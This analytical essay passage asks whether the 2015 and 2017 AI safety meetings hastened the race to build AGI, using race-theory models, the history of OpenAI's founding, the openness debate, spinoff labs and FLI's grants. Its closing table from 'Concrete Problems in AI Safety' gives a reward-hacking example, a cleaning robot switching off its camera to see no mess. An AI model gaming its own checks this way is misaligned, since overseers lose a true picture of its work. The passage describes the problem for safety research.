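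FLI's part in this was small. Hassabis and Suleyman could have asked for a meeting at any time, because they had known Hoffman since at least the SpaceX meeting, and Page and Walker worked for the company that owned DeepMind. Asilomar put them all in one place for three days, away from the office. That may have made the conversation easier to start, but the plan would very probably have gone ahead without Asilomar.

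### The race model

Critics worry about such contacts because rivals who know more about each other may take greater risks. Armstrong and colleagues worked out when this happens in their 2013 model of a race to build the first AI.

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Dropping precautions can raise a team's score by at most one point, so skill decides most races when µ is large, but a less skilled team can easily win by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

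A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, depends on what the teams know:

| Teams know | Safety level (never above 1) | Chance of disaster |
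|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | *s* = µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own capability | *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if µ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Leader's *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if µ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ] |

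The first safety level is the one at which a team neither gains nor loses by cutting its precautions by a small amount, ε. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds a risk of ε. The expected gain, *se*ε/µ, equals the expected loss, ε/*n*, when *s* = µ/(*en*).

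If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful, while a weak one takes more risks in the hope of winning. The most capable team still always wins, so the danger is mainly in races where all the teams are weak.

When all information is public, the runner-up's incentives limit how careful the leader can be. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up has to set its own safety more than Δ lower, which gives it at best an *s* − Δ chance of a safe success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It will hold back as long as (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. A leader that took more precautions than this would lose the race to a more reckless team.

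### A race between two teams

Take two teams with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, so that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. Team A's capability is 1.5 and Team B's is 1.2.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both take full precautions, and A wins with a safe AI. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would add about 5 percentage points to its chance of winning, but it would also run a 10 per cent risk of disaster in the half of all races that it would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing.

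If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that value under the formula. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, and the chance of disaster is now 25 per cent.

If both capabilities are public, A knows that its lead is only 0.3, so it can't choose a safety level above 0.3 without risking defeat. If A had chosen 0.5, B could have dropped to 0.19 and narrowly won, and B would rather have a 19 per cent chance of its own success than watch A succeed. A wins again, but the chance of disaster is now 70 per cent.

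The danger arises because the two teams are close. If B's capability were 0.4, A would lead by 1.1 and could take full precautions, because B could not catch up even by taking none. Making both capabilities public would then remove the 25 per cent risk that A runs when it knows only its own. Public information therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, so its overall effect depends on how often each kind of race occurs.

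Averaging over all possible capabilities, still with µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

In this example, adding a third team increases the danger more than making information public does. The model therefore makes the charge that a meeting helped create a new lab more serious than the charge that it leaked information between existing labs. A team with no competitors has no reason to skimp on safety, which is consistent with the single-project view.

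The ordering can change if skill matters little and the teams are not very hostile. At µ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities face a 78 per cent chance of disaster, and making all capabilities public lowers it to 67 per cent. More teams can also reduce the danger when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal, because it becomes unlikely that all of them are weak. But the danger is never lower than when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own.

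A meeting can also change how the teams feel about each other, which the critics' argument tends to leave out. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity, and they warn that secrecy can get in the way. Suppose two hostile teams know only their own strength, and a conference lets them learn everything about each other. In the example, the risk rises from 33 to 42 per cent. If the conference also lowers enmity from 1 to 0.76, the risk returns to 33 per cent, and any larger reduction in enmity makes the world safer than it was before the conference.

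By this standard the SpaceX meeting probably did harm, even if the attendees shared little technical information, because Musk left with a lower opinion of Google's oversight and Hassabis later felt that his guests had betrayed him. There is too little evidence to say whether OpenAI and DeepMind trusted each other more after Asilomar. Eight months later, OpenAI's founders were still writing about their fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis.

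### When winning depends on luck

The 2013 model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this assumption with a formula that allows for luck. The paper is about competing states, but its reasoning also applies to labs. If two competitors' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability exp(*mk*₁)/[exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)], where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning when *m* = 1 and 95 per cent when *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the higher-scoring competitor's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent, as in the 2013 model.

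They found that public information makes the race safer than private information does, except when even a small lead is likely to settle the outcome. When luck largely determines the result, a close competitor has less to gain by cutting corners, while one that learns it is far behind still has a reason to give up. What Armstrong and colleagues call the "curse of too much information" therefore applies mainly to races that small leads decide.

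Mistaken beliefs can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a competitor who overestimates a rival may put too much effort into speed and too little into safety. Their example is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Musk's advice to overestimate competitors encourages this mistake, and an honest briefing about DeepMind's difficulties might have calmed him.

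*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues that publishing what existing AI systems can and can't do considerably reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if the results attract more investment. The race model is instead about how close each team is to a system that nobody has built yet. A safety meeting could encourage labs to share what their existing systems can do without requiring them to reveal their plans.

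### How well the model fits 2015

The assumption that a team does not know its own capability fits 2015 rather well, though it seems odd. Armstrong and colleagues point out that AI researchers were in roughly that position. They knew what money and people they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Sutskever's reply to Musk in February 2016, that the field still lacked key ideas, supports this. If DeepMind did not know how close it was to AGI, it could not have revealed that information at SpaceX or anywhere else, only its staff, budget and current projects.

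The search for missing ideas also makes luck more important. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to be less decisive when competitors have to explore a wide range of ideas, and more decisive when they are improving an existing technology. AGI research in 2015 fits the first case much better. In their model, sharing information tends to reduce the danger in that case.

The assumption of strong enmity fits Musk but perhaps not DeepMind. The model gives every team the same level of enmity, *e*, but Musk dreaded DeepMind, while DeepMind was far ahead and, in Mallaby's words, "super chill" about OpenAI. Musk still felt this way in December 2018. Internal Tech Emails lists a message he wrote that month with the subject that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Hassabis.

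The model fits worst on the decision to found a new team, which matters most to the charge that the meetings accelerated the race. It starts with a fixed number of teams and cannot explain why anyone would add another. In the model, a team that knows it is hopelessly behind should give up and let the leader be careful. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015. He took this as a reason to start a competitor.

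He could do so because he could buy capability. In the model, each team's skill is fixed, so a team that is behind can catch up only by being less careful. OpenAI hired Sutskever away from Google, which strengthened OpenAI and weakened Google. By Musk's account, the hire also ended his friendship with Page, so it increased the enmity. As late as October 2020, Altman wrote that OpenAI could not match DeepMind without many billions of dollars. He responded to a stronger rival by looking for money, which would speed up progress but would not necessarily make either lab less careful.

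In 2015 the labs also had few precautions they could skip to move faster. Neither lab had a system so dangerous that testing it would have taken months, and nobody knew which precautions an AGI would need. The model's central trade-off between speed and safety became more realistic once the labs had powerful products and competed to release them. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Mallaby asked Hassabis how he felt. Hassabis said that it was war, and that OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's front lawn.

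## Whether the race would have started anyway

The fourth premise of the charge is that OpenAI made the race start earlier, move faster or proceed less carefully. The fifth is that without the meetings this would have happened later or not at all. Both depend on how much competition there would have been without OpenAI. By the end of 2015, large companies had been bidding for AI researchers for three years. Hassabis's conflict with OpenAI began almost eight years after the San Juan meeting.

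### The bidding before OpenAI

In the autumn of 2012, Hinton, Sutskever and another of Hinton's students published the results of AlexNet, their image-recognition program. Metz and colleagues report that Baidu soon offered the three $12 million to join the company in Beijing. Hinton declined, but the offer made him wonder what they were worth, so he held an auction. Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid against Baidu. DeepMind dropped out early. Microsoft quit when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and quit again. Baidu and Google were still raising their bids when Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

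FLI did not exist yet. The runner-up was Chinese, and DeepMind, the lab whose founders worried most about safety, also bid and lost. By the end of the year, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind. According to Mallaby's history of the company, Thiel stopped investing in DeepMind at about the same time, partly because the price was too high and partly because AI had become too mainstream for him.

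By early 2016, job offers to leading researchers had passed $1 million a year, and OpenAI may have pushed them up a little. But most of the money came from companies that wanted better search, translation and advertising, and would have wanted those things even without a rival nonprofit.

The technology was also becoming easier to copy. Hinton's students had trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games, and computing power kept getting cheaper. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that processes all the words of a passage at once and so makes good use of many chips. Nearly every large language model since then, including OpenAI's, has relied on it. OpenAI had no part in inventing it, and anyone could read the paper.

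Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander wrote in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that people in the field had given him the impression of "a competition that was heating up". He thought that several careless teams were moving faster than anyone had expected, and that OpenAI was a desperate response to them. He didn't name the people or the teams, so this is hearsay, but he wrote it before OpenAI had done anything that could have made a competitor hurry.

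All this is good evidence that companies would have competed over AI, but much weaker evidence that they would have raced to build AGI. Of the companies with substantial funding in 2015, only DeepMind and the smaller Vicarious said they were trying to build AGI, and in December of that year the heads of research at Facebook and Baidu were still publicly dismissing the idea. A company that falls behind in translation software loses some customers. It has no reason to believe the winner will rule the world, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety.

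### What OpenAI added

In an early email that Musk's lawsuit later made public, OpenAI's leaders attributed 95 per cent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. They reasoned that a large cluster of computers had previously let Google run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university could keep up. Once a single experiment could use the whole cluster, they expected labs without a large cluster to fall behind.

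According to Effron, in *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*, Hassabis by contrast spread DeepMind's research across every promising approach, and the company missed ChatGPT as a result. The notes to another podcast interview with Mallaby, Hidden Forces' *The God Machine*, mention Hassabis's early scepticism about language models and the transformer. Mallaby says Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force. Around 2019 DeepMind also underestimated scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as they get more computing power and data.

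OpenAI needed a lot of money to act on its bet, particularly after Musk left. Metz and colleagues trace its deal with Microsoft to a chance meeting between Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a conference in Sun Valley. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model built under Amodei's leadership, in the summer of 2020. In August 2022 it showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates, who had doubted that language models could do anything requiring critical thought. GPT-4 answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on an advanced biology test.

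On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with methods that came partly from safety research. It had more than 100 million users within two months, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese profile of a philosopher at DeepMind. Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, and Google's shares were down 11 per cent three months after ChatGPT's release. Google also moved its language-model researchers into DeepMind, where the freedom to do pure science shrank considerably. According to Huxiu, four technology companies planned to spend a total of $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

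OpenAI was probably less careful than it would have been without a competitor. Mallaby writes that the labs had been fairly cautious about releasing new models before ChatGPT. OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a rumour that Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff, was about to release something similar. Anthropic did have such a chatbot but wasn't about to release it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn about this mistake of overestimating a rival.

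Without ChatGPT, some company would surely have released a similar product eventually, perhaps within a year or two, and the public would presumably have liked it just as much. Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but held it back from the general public. It had a profitable search business and a reputation to protect, so it might have released its chatbot slowly.

The fourth premise therefore looks true from 2022 onwards, because OpenAI was an additional entrant, brought investment forward and made Google less patient. It looks doubtful for earlier years, when DeepMind was relaxed about its new competitor. This delay matters for the charge against the meetings because the transformer, Musk's departure, Microsoft's money and a false rumour all came between OpenAI's founding and its large effect on the race, and nobody in San Juan had determined, or could have determined, any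 of them.

### The argument over inevitability

Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was bound to happen, partly because of human nature and competition. In Mounk's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, he says that new technology both excites and frightens people, but they go ahead anyway; otherwise "humans would still be living in caves". He told Goldsmith, in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, that if Hassabis gave up his job for a professorship, the race would carry on without him.

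One person's decision very likely makes no difference to the race in 2026, but it may have made one in 2015, when DeepMind had hardly any competition. Human nature may explain why somebody would build AGI sooner or later, but it gives no reason to expect a second lab in 2015 rather than in 2022.

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book in 2026, praised it as history but was not convinced that the race was inevitable. He disputed a passage saying that rivalry between the United States and China had made it almost impossible to restrain rivalry among American labs, though he wasn't sure whether Mallaby held this view or was reporting Hassabis's. McCluskey pointed out that countries more hostile to each other than these two had agreed on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. He also thought that, according to much of the book's own evidence, Altman and Musk started the race for reasons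 unrelated to China.

The founders' published emails from 2015 support him on that last point, since they worried about Google and Facebook. But China still matters to the counterfactual. Baidu was prepared to pay $43 million for Hinton's team in 2012. In his interview with Goldsmith, Mallaby says that America's lead over China in AI has shrunk since 2022 to about six months or less, despite restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If Chinese companies could come that close without the best chips, they would probably have become serious competitors eventually even if OpenAI had never existed. It might have taken them years longer, however, because ChatGPT showed everyone what to build.

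The same dispute broke out that year in a LessWrong thread that William Kiely started. One participant wrote that it was as if the AI safety community had created OpenAI. Another replied that this was literally true, and called it well understood that Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference had led directly to Musk organising the lab. The second commenter gave no evidence and also got the order wrong, because Altman wrote to Musk first.

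In the longest reply in the thread, one commenter granted that safety advocates had helped start the race, since they had persuaded Musk that AI mattered and some of them had welcomed OpenAI's founding. But the commenter argued that the race would have started without them, because AI was always going to be important, a market economy would produce several firms trying to build it, and the founders of each firm would say they were saving the world from a monopoly. The commenter added that Musk might have needed a different sales pitch and that the timing might have changed. Three readers marked that they disagreed but didn't explain why.

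The reply's concession about timing gives critics much of what they need, since the fifth premise requires only a delay. A second firm is almost certain to enter a market eventually, but by 2015 the market had shown little interest in AGI as a product. Before Google bought DeepMind, the company's own investors had found it hard to see how it would make money.

The strongest evidence against the fifth premise is that the founders had many chances to meet. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman complains that people have made a myth of the Rosewood dinner, when there were "many dinners that year", particularly that summer, and many of them with Musk. If one of those dinners or the San Juan meeting had not happened, another meeting might have had the same result. Musk and Altman knew the same small circle of investors, had read the same book and already feared the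 same company, so stopping them from founding a lab would have taken much more than cancelling a conference.

### One lab or several

Whether any of this acceleration was harmful depends partly on whether the world would have been safer with fewer labs. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* is an early and clear argument that it would have been. The blog post appeared soon after Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds safety research, made its largest grant ever to OpenAI in return for a seat on the lab's board. It argues that DeepMind had a comfortable lead before OpenAI was founded, so DeepMind's researchers could have stopped to check their work if they ever thought they were close to something dangerous. Once they had a close competitor, they could no longer stop without risking that lead, which made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been on its own.

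The post also describes how two well-meaning teams can push each other to rush. Each has more reason to trust itself than the other. If one team sees the other hurrying and fears it will make a fatal mistake, it may release its own system early, believing that system is probably safe. The argument is strongest if an intelligence explosion is possible, since there would then be no chance to correct an error. The author thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything close to superintelligence. In that case, the harm would be that OpenAI drew money and talented people away from alignment research. The author had discussed OpenAI with many people who worried about AI risk and found none who would personally defend the original idea.

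DeepMind's founders had held the single-project view for much the same reason. Mallaby writes that, to people who held this view, OpenAI's founding was like the Fall in the Garden of Eden.

But Google owned the leading project in 2015, and a lab's owner decides how to use the time that a long lead gives the lab. From 2016 to 2019 Hassabis held secret negotiations, known inside DeepMind as Project Mario, for the independent oversight that the founders had asked for when they sold the company. The negotiations failed because Google would not let outsiders have a say over its technology, Mallaby told Mounk. Google has also agreed to let the American military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, Huxiu reports, although the founders had made a ban on military use a condition of the sale.

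A supporter of a single project could argue that competition made Google break its promises. That is plausible for the military agreement, which came after ChatGPT, but less so for oversight, which Google was already refusing when DeepMind was far ahead and OpenAI was a small nonprofit. Musk judged Hassabis too harshly in fearing a monopoly, but it was reasonable to doubt that Google would accept outside control of AGI.

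Creating a competitor was still a strange remedy, because OpenAI had no power over Google's decisions about safety and could influence them only by threatening Google's business. OpenAI's founders knew that a race would be dangerous. In 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. In 2022, however, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a rumour.

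New labs might also make each other more careful. Mallaby told Mounk that OpenAI's founders had wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's to be safer than OpenAI, which he called "a competitive safety thing". A reputation for care can attract researchers and customers. But Mallaby also says safety is partly a public good. A lab that prevents a disaster protects its rivals and everyone else but can't charge them for it, so it will spend less on prevention than society would want. Adding labs doesn't fix that. Hassabis seems to have reached a similar conclusion. According to Effron, he used to believe that one lab could take on the responsibility for safety, and he now thinks only governments can solve the problem.

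If the alternative to Google with several competitors was Google alone, Google alone would probably have been somewhat safer, because its managers would have had less reason to hurry. The advantage is smaller than the single-project view suggests, since nobody could have made them spend the extra time on safety. A Google monopoly would also have left one company in control of AGI, and someone who fears that as much as an accident may reasonably prefer the race.

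### The dispute over openness

OpenAI originally planned to counter monopoly by giving its work away. At the launch, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone". When Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs working together would stop the occasional bad actor.

Alexander thought this was the wrong villain. In *Should AI Be Open?* he imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a big lead. But if he publishes his methods, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on an AI while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI advances.

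Alexander's argument on Slate Star Codex depends on two assumptions. The first is a hard takeoff, a jump from weak AI to superintelligence too quick for anyone to adjust to. The second is that such a machine is difficult to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, sharing AI widely stops one owner from becoming too powerful. But Alexander thought a slow monopoly was a tolerable danger, because governments had restrained powerful companies before and competitors had eventually caught up with Microsoft. An AI that could defeat a government before the government noticed would have to improve very quickly. In that case the first assumption would hold, and sharing the AI widely would be reckless.

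FLI reposted Alexander's essay on its website the same day, so the organisers of the San Juan meeting were willing to publish strong criticism of a lab that their staff had welcomed. Hassabis recommended the essay to Musk on 2 January 2016, in the email objecting to OpenAI's plans. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within an hour.

Sutskever conceded most of the argument. He wrote that if there was a hard takeoff and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name means that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, and that it is "totally OK to not share the science" (reproduced in Willison, 2024). He still thought sharing was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being.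 Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Three weeks after the launch, then, OpenAI's leaders were telling each other something different from what they told the public. The email also weakens Yudkowsky's complaint about openness, because the founders did not intend to give away a finished AGI. But the complaint still has some force, because according to Sutskever they meant to keep publishing for some years, and it is early publications that help competitors get started.

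People who worried about AI were divided over how open labs should be. In a 2016 paper, whose abstract O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) quotes, Bostrom thought that labs could safely be open about their safety measures and goals. But openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could bring competitors so close together that no lab could take any precautions and still win. Krakovna wrote for FLI in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people were "justifiably afraid" of leaving AGI and its values in the hands of a few. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hibbard replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would depend on the scale of computing resources available. If it takes a vast data centre, an unscrupulous person can't run stolen plans at home, and the danger comes from secret projects large enough to own such a data centre.

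So far, Hibbard has been right on that point about the most advanced systems, which cost far more to train than any individual could afford. But running a finished model is much cheaper than training it. Mallaby told Mounk about a group that had used Anthropic's Claude to carry out a huge theft of electoral records in Mexico. Anthropic could shut the group out because the model ran on servers it controlled. If the group had downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained network anyone can copy, nobody could have stopped it in this way.

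OpenAI's openness probably made less difference than either side expected. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already publishing regularly in 2015, and Google's paper on the transformer was the most useful thing any lab gave its rivals. OpenAI became less open as it advanced, while Meta and several Chinese and French companies released powerful open-weight models. Google releases them too, although Hassabis considers them dangerous.

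### Labs that came out of OpenAI

OpenAI also increased the number of competitors by producing founders. Three later labs have a direct connection to it:

| Lab | Year | Connection to OpenAI | Without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | About 15 of its staff left to found it | Probably no lab with this team at this time |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started it | Musk might well have started a lab earlier |
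| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Sutskever co-founded it after leaving | Sutskever might have stayed at Google |

Anthropic is the clearest descendant of OpenAI, where its founders learned to build large language models. Amodei disliked the Microsoft deal because he thought it was making OpenAI too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman and left when it refused. Within about two years they had accepted promises of $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, which also owned DeepMind, one of their competitors.

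The connection to xAI is weaker. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in 2013, before OpenAI or the San Juan meeting, and he tried to take control of OpenAI in 2017. If Altman had never written to him, he might have founded a company like xAI years before 2023, so OpenAI may even have delayed xAI by occupying his attention.

Sutskever's company grew more directly out of OpenAI. He helped remove Altman in November 2023, left after Altman's return, and set up a lab whose only planned product was a safe superintelligence. He would have had the scientific reputation to found a lab anyway, but if he had stayed at Google, he would not have had this quarrel to leave over or eight years' experience running a lab.

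OpenAI influenced other competitors through its example rather than by supplying their staff. Former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in France in 2023, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, started the same year. *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, The Wire's review of Mallaby's book, treats DeepSeek's emergence as the sign that by 2025 the race had too many centres for anyone to govern. Both companies had the transformer and the money, and ChatGPT had shown that there was a market. If Google had shown this first, they would probably have followed Google.

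### A rough estimate

A simple calculation shows how much these judgements matter. Suppose that without OpenAI there would have been a 15 per cent chance each year that somebody founded a second serious AGI lab. The average wait in years, *W*, would then satisfy *W* = 1 + 0.85*W*, because one year passes in any case and there is an 85 per cent chance that the wait then starts again. Solving this gives *W* = 1/0.15, or about 6.7 years.

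Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that OpenAI would not have existed without the meetings, and an 80 per cent chance that they made no difference to when the second lab arrived. The expected effect of the meetings is then to bring that arrival forward by 0.2 × 6.7 years, or about 1.3 years.

Both inputs are guesses, but history gives a little support to the 15 per cent. In the four full years between DeepMind's founding and the San Juan meeting, nobody founded a comparable second lab. A standard rule for estimating a chance from very few observations, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. That gives 1/6, or about 17 per cent a year. The table varies both numbers:

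| Yearly chance of a second lab | Average wait | Meetings decisive: 5% | Meetings decisive: 20% | Meetings decisive: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 1.0 year | 4.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 15% | 6.7 years | 0.3 years | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 30% | 3.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 0.1 years | 0.4 years | 1.0 year |

The results range from about five weeks to ten years, so any single figure stated with confidence rests on an unstated assumption. The top row, which assumes a yearly chance of 5 per cent, is hard to believe. It implies a 60 per cent probability of no second lab even after ten years, in a decade when computing got much cheaper and Google published the transformer.

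The yearly chance would also have risen as the technology improved. If it was 15 per cent for five years and 50 per cent after that, the average wait falls from 6.7 to 4.6 years, and the expected acceleration falls from 1.3 years to about 11 months. A 20 per cent chance that the meetings were decisive seems high, because little connects San Juan with OpenAI's founding. If that chance was 5 per cent and the yearly chance stayed at 15 per cent, the expected acceleration is four months.

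These figures describe when a second lab would have opened, not when somebody will build AGI. Many of the people OpenAI hired would have worked on AI elsewhere, some of them at Google, which had more computers. A lab that starts late can also catch up by copying published work and buying better chips. Anthropic began eleven years after DeepMind, and in 2026 Mounk called it "in some ways the leader of the pack". If each year's delay in founding a second lab would have delayed AGI by three months, an expected acceleration of 1.3 years for the lab becomes about four months for AGI. If the meetings had only a 5 per cent chance of being decisive, the expected acceleration of AGI falls to about one month.

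The three-month figure is also a guess, and the true number could be larger, since OpenAI was unusually quick to commit to building larger models and a different second lab might not have done so. The calculation also leaves out how carefully the labs work. A lab that brought AGI forward by only a month could still do great harm if it led its competitors to shorten their safety tests. It might do more harm than a lab that brought AGI forward by a year but used the time to find out how to make such systems safe.

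## Grants, norms and joint research that followed the meetings

Defenders of the meetings can name several good things that followed them by July 2018. Musk paid for the first grants competition in AI safety, researchers began to treat safety as ordinary technical work, OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper together, and OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival came close to building AGI. The meetings had much more to do with some of these developments than with others.

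### Musk's $10 million

The grants are the easiest result to trace to San Juan. Musk announced his gift within two weeks of the conference. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported for FLI that the wide support for the open letter had prompted the gift, and Musk said much the same at the time. He had feared AI for more than two years, so he might eventually have paid for safety research anyway. But the letter came out of the meeting, and without the letter he is unlikely to have given so much to an institute founded the year before, so it is fair to say that the meeting caused the grants.

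Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Musk's gift covered $6 million of the round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff thought FLI would otherwise have to reject good proposals, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). In July 2015 FLI chose 37 projects and planned to spend about $7 million on them. The final figure was $6.5 million, according to FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

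Some of the money went to law, economics and policy. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $1.5 million for a centre, run by Oxford and Cambridge, on the long-term effects of AI. Most grants were far smaller. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced that her forecasting project had received $49,310, which would pay for one part-time researcher for a year. Other recipients studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, or how soldiers could keep control of autonomous weapons. Three projects were about how a machine could learn what people want. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), Russell and Owain Evans, for example, worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. Christiano received $50,000 for a related project.

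Open Philanthropy reviewed the results after eighteen months. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that recipients had organised or attended, but these totals are weak evidence of quality, and the reviewers' judgements are more useful. The reviewers thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. They thought nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. But eight grants went to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, and the reviewers thought these people might well have done similar work anyway. The reviewers had also become more worried that some academics were describing their existing research as safety research to get funding. They had not studied the projects in depth, and FLI's staff read the review before publication.

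GiveWell noted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the first round's winners, perhaps because the small budgets had led strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw. DeepMind and OpenAI were both relying on deep learning, so the grants did least to advance the technology the labs were competing to build.

FLI held a second grant round in 2018. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for a total of $47 million, and FLI had $2 million to give. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, listed ten winners. Allan Dafoe of Yale received $276,000 for research on the governance of AI, and The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study how to make competitors in an AI race keep safety agreements. Asilomar directly influenced this round,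 because FLI asked in its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* for research that served the goals in "the Principles".

Musk gave nearly four times as much to OpenAI as he pledged to FLI. If the San Juan meeting led to both, it led to more money for competition than for safety research. But the evidence connecting the meeting to the FLI grants is strong, while there is only weak evidence of a link to OpenAI.

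### Safety as ordinary research

FLI's organisers thought the San Juan meeting had changed researchers' minds. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, also wrote that the meeting seemed to make many prominent people take AI safety more seriously. Open Philanthropy was not neutral, because it was explaining why it wanted to fund FLI, but it had less reason than the organisers to exaggerate.

According to Open Philanthropy, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell then persuaded the foundation to put similar language into one of its calls for proposals.

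FLI kept in touch with its guests after the conference. In 2015 it held two dinners near San Francisco where grant recipients could meet other machine-learning researchers, according to Conn (2015). Sutskever spoke at another of its dinners on 29 June 2015, alongside Russell and Tallinn, five days after Altman had sent Musk his plan for a lab. One of OpenAI's founders was therefore still involved with FLI while the others were planning OpenAI. Defenders of the meetings could point out that the talk shows Sutskever stayed interested in safety, while critics could point out that he was still talking to people who took AGI seriously in the months before he agreed to help build it.

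The most influential early paper came a year later. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a machine-learning system could cause accidents. Three of the six authors worked at Google, one at OpenAI, and two at universities. Their running example was a robot that cleans an office:

| Problem | How the cleaning robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
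| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away somebody's phone because nobody has time to check every item |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits from the office in a factory, where they are dangerous |

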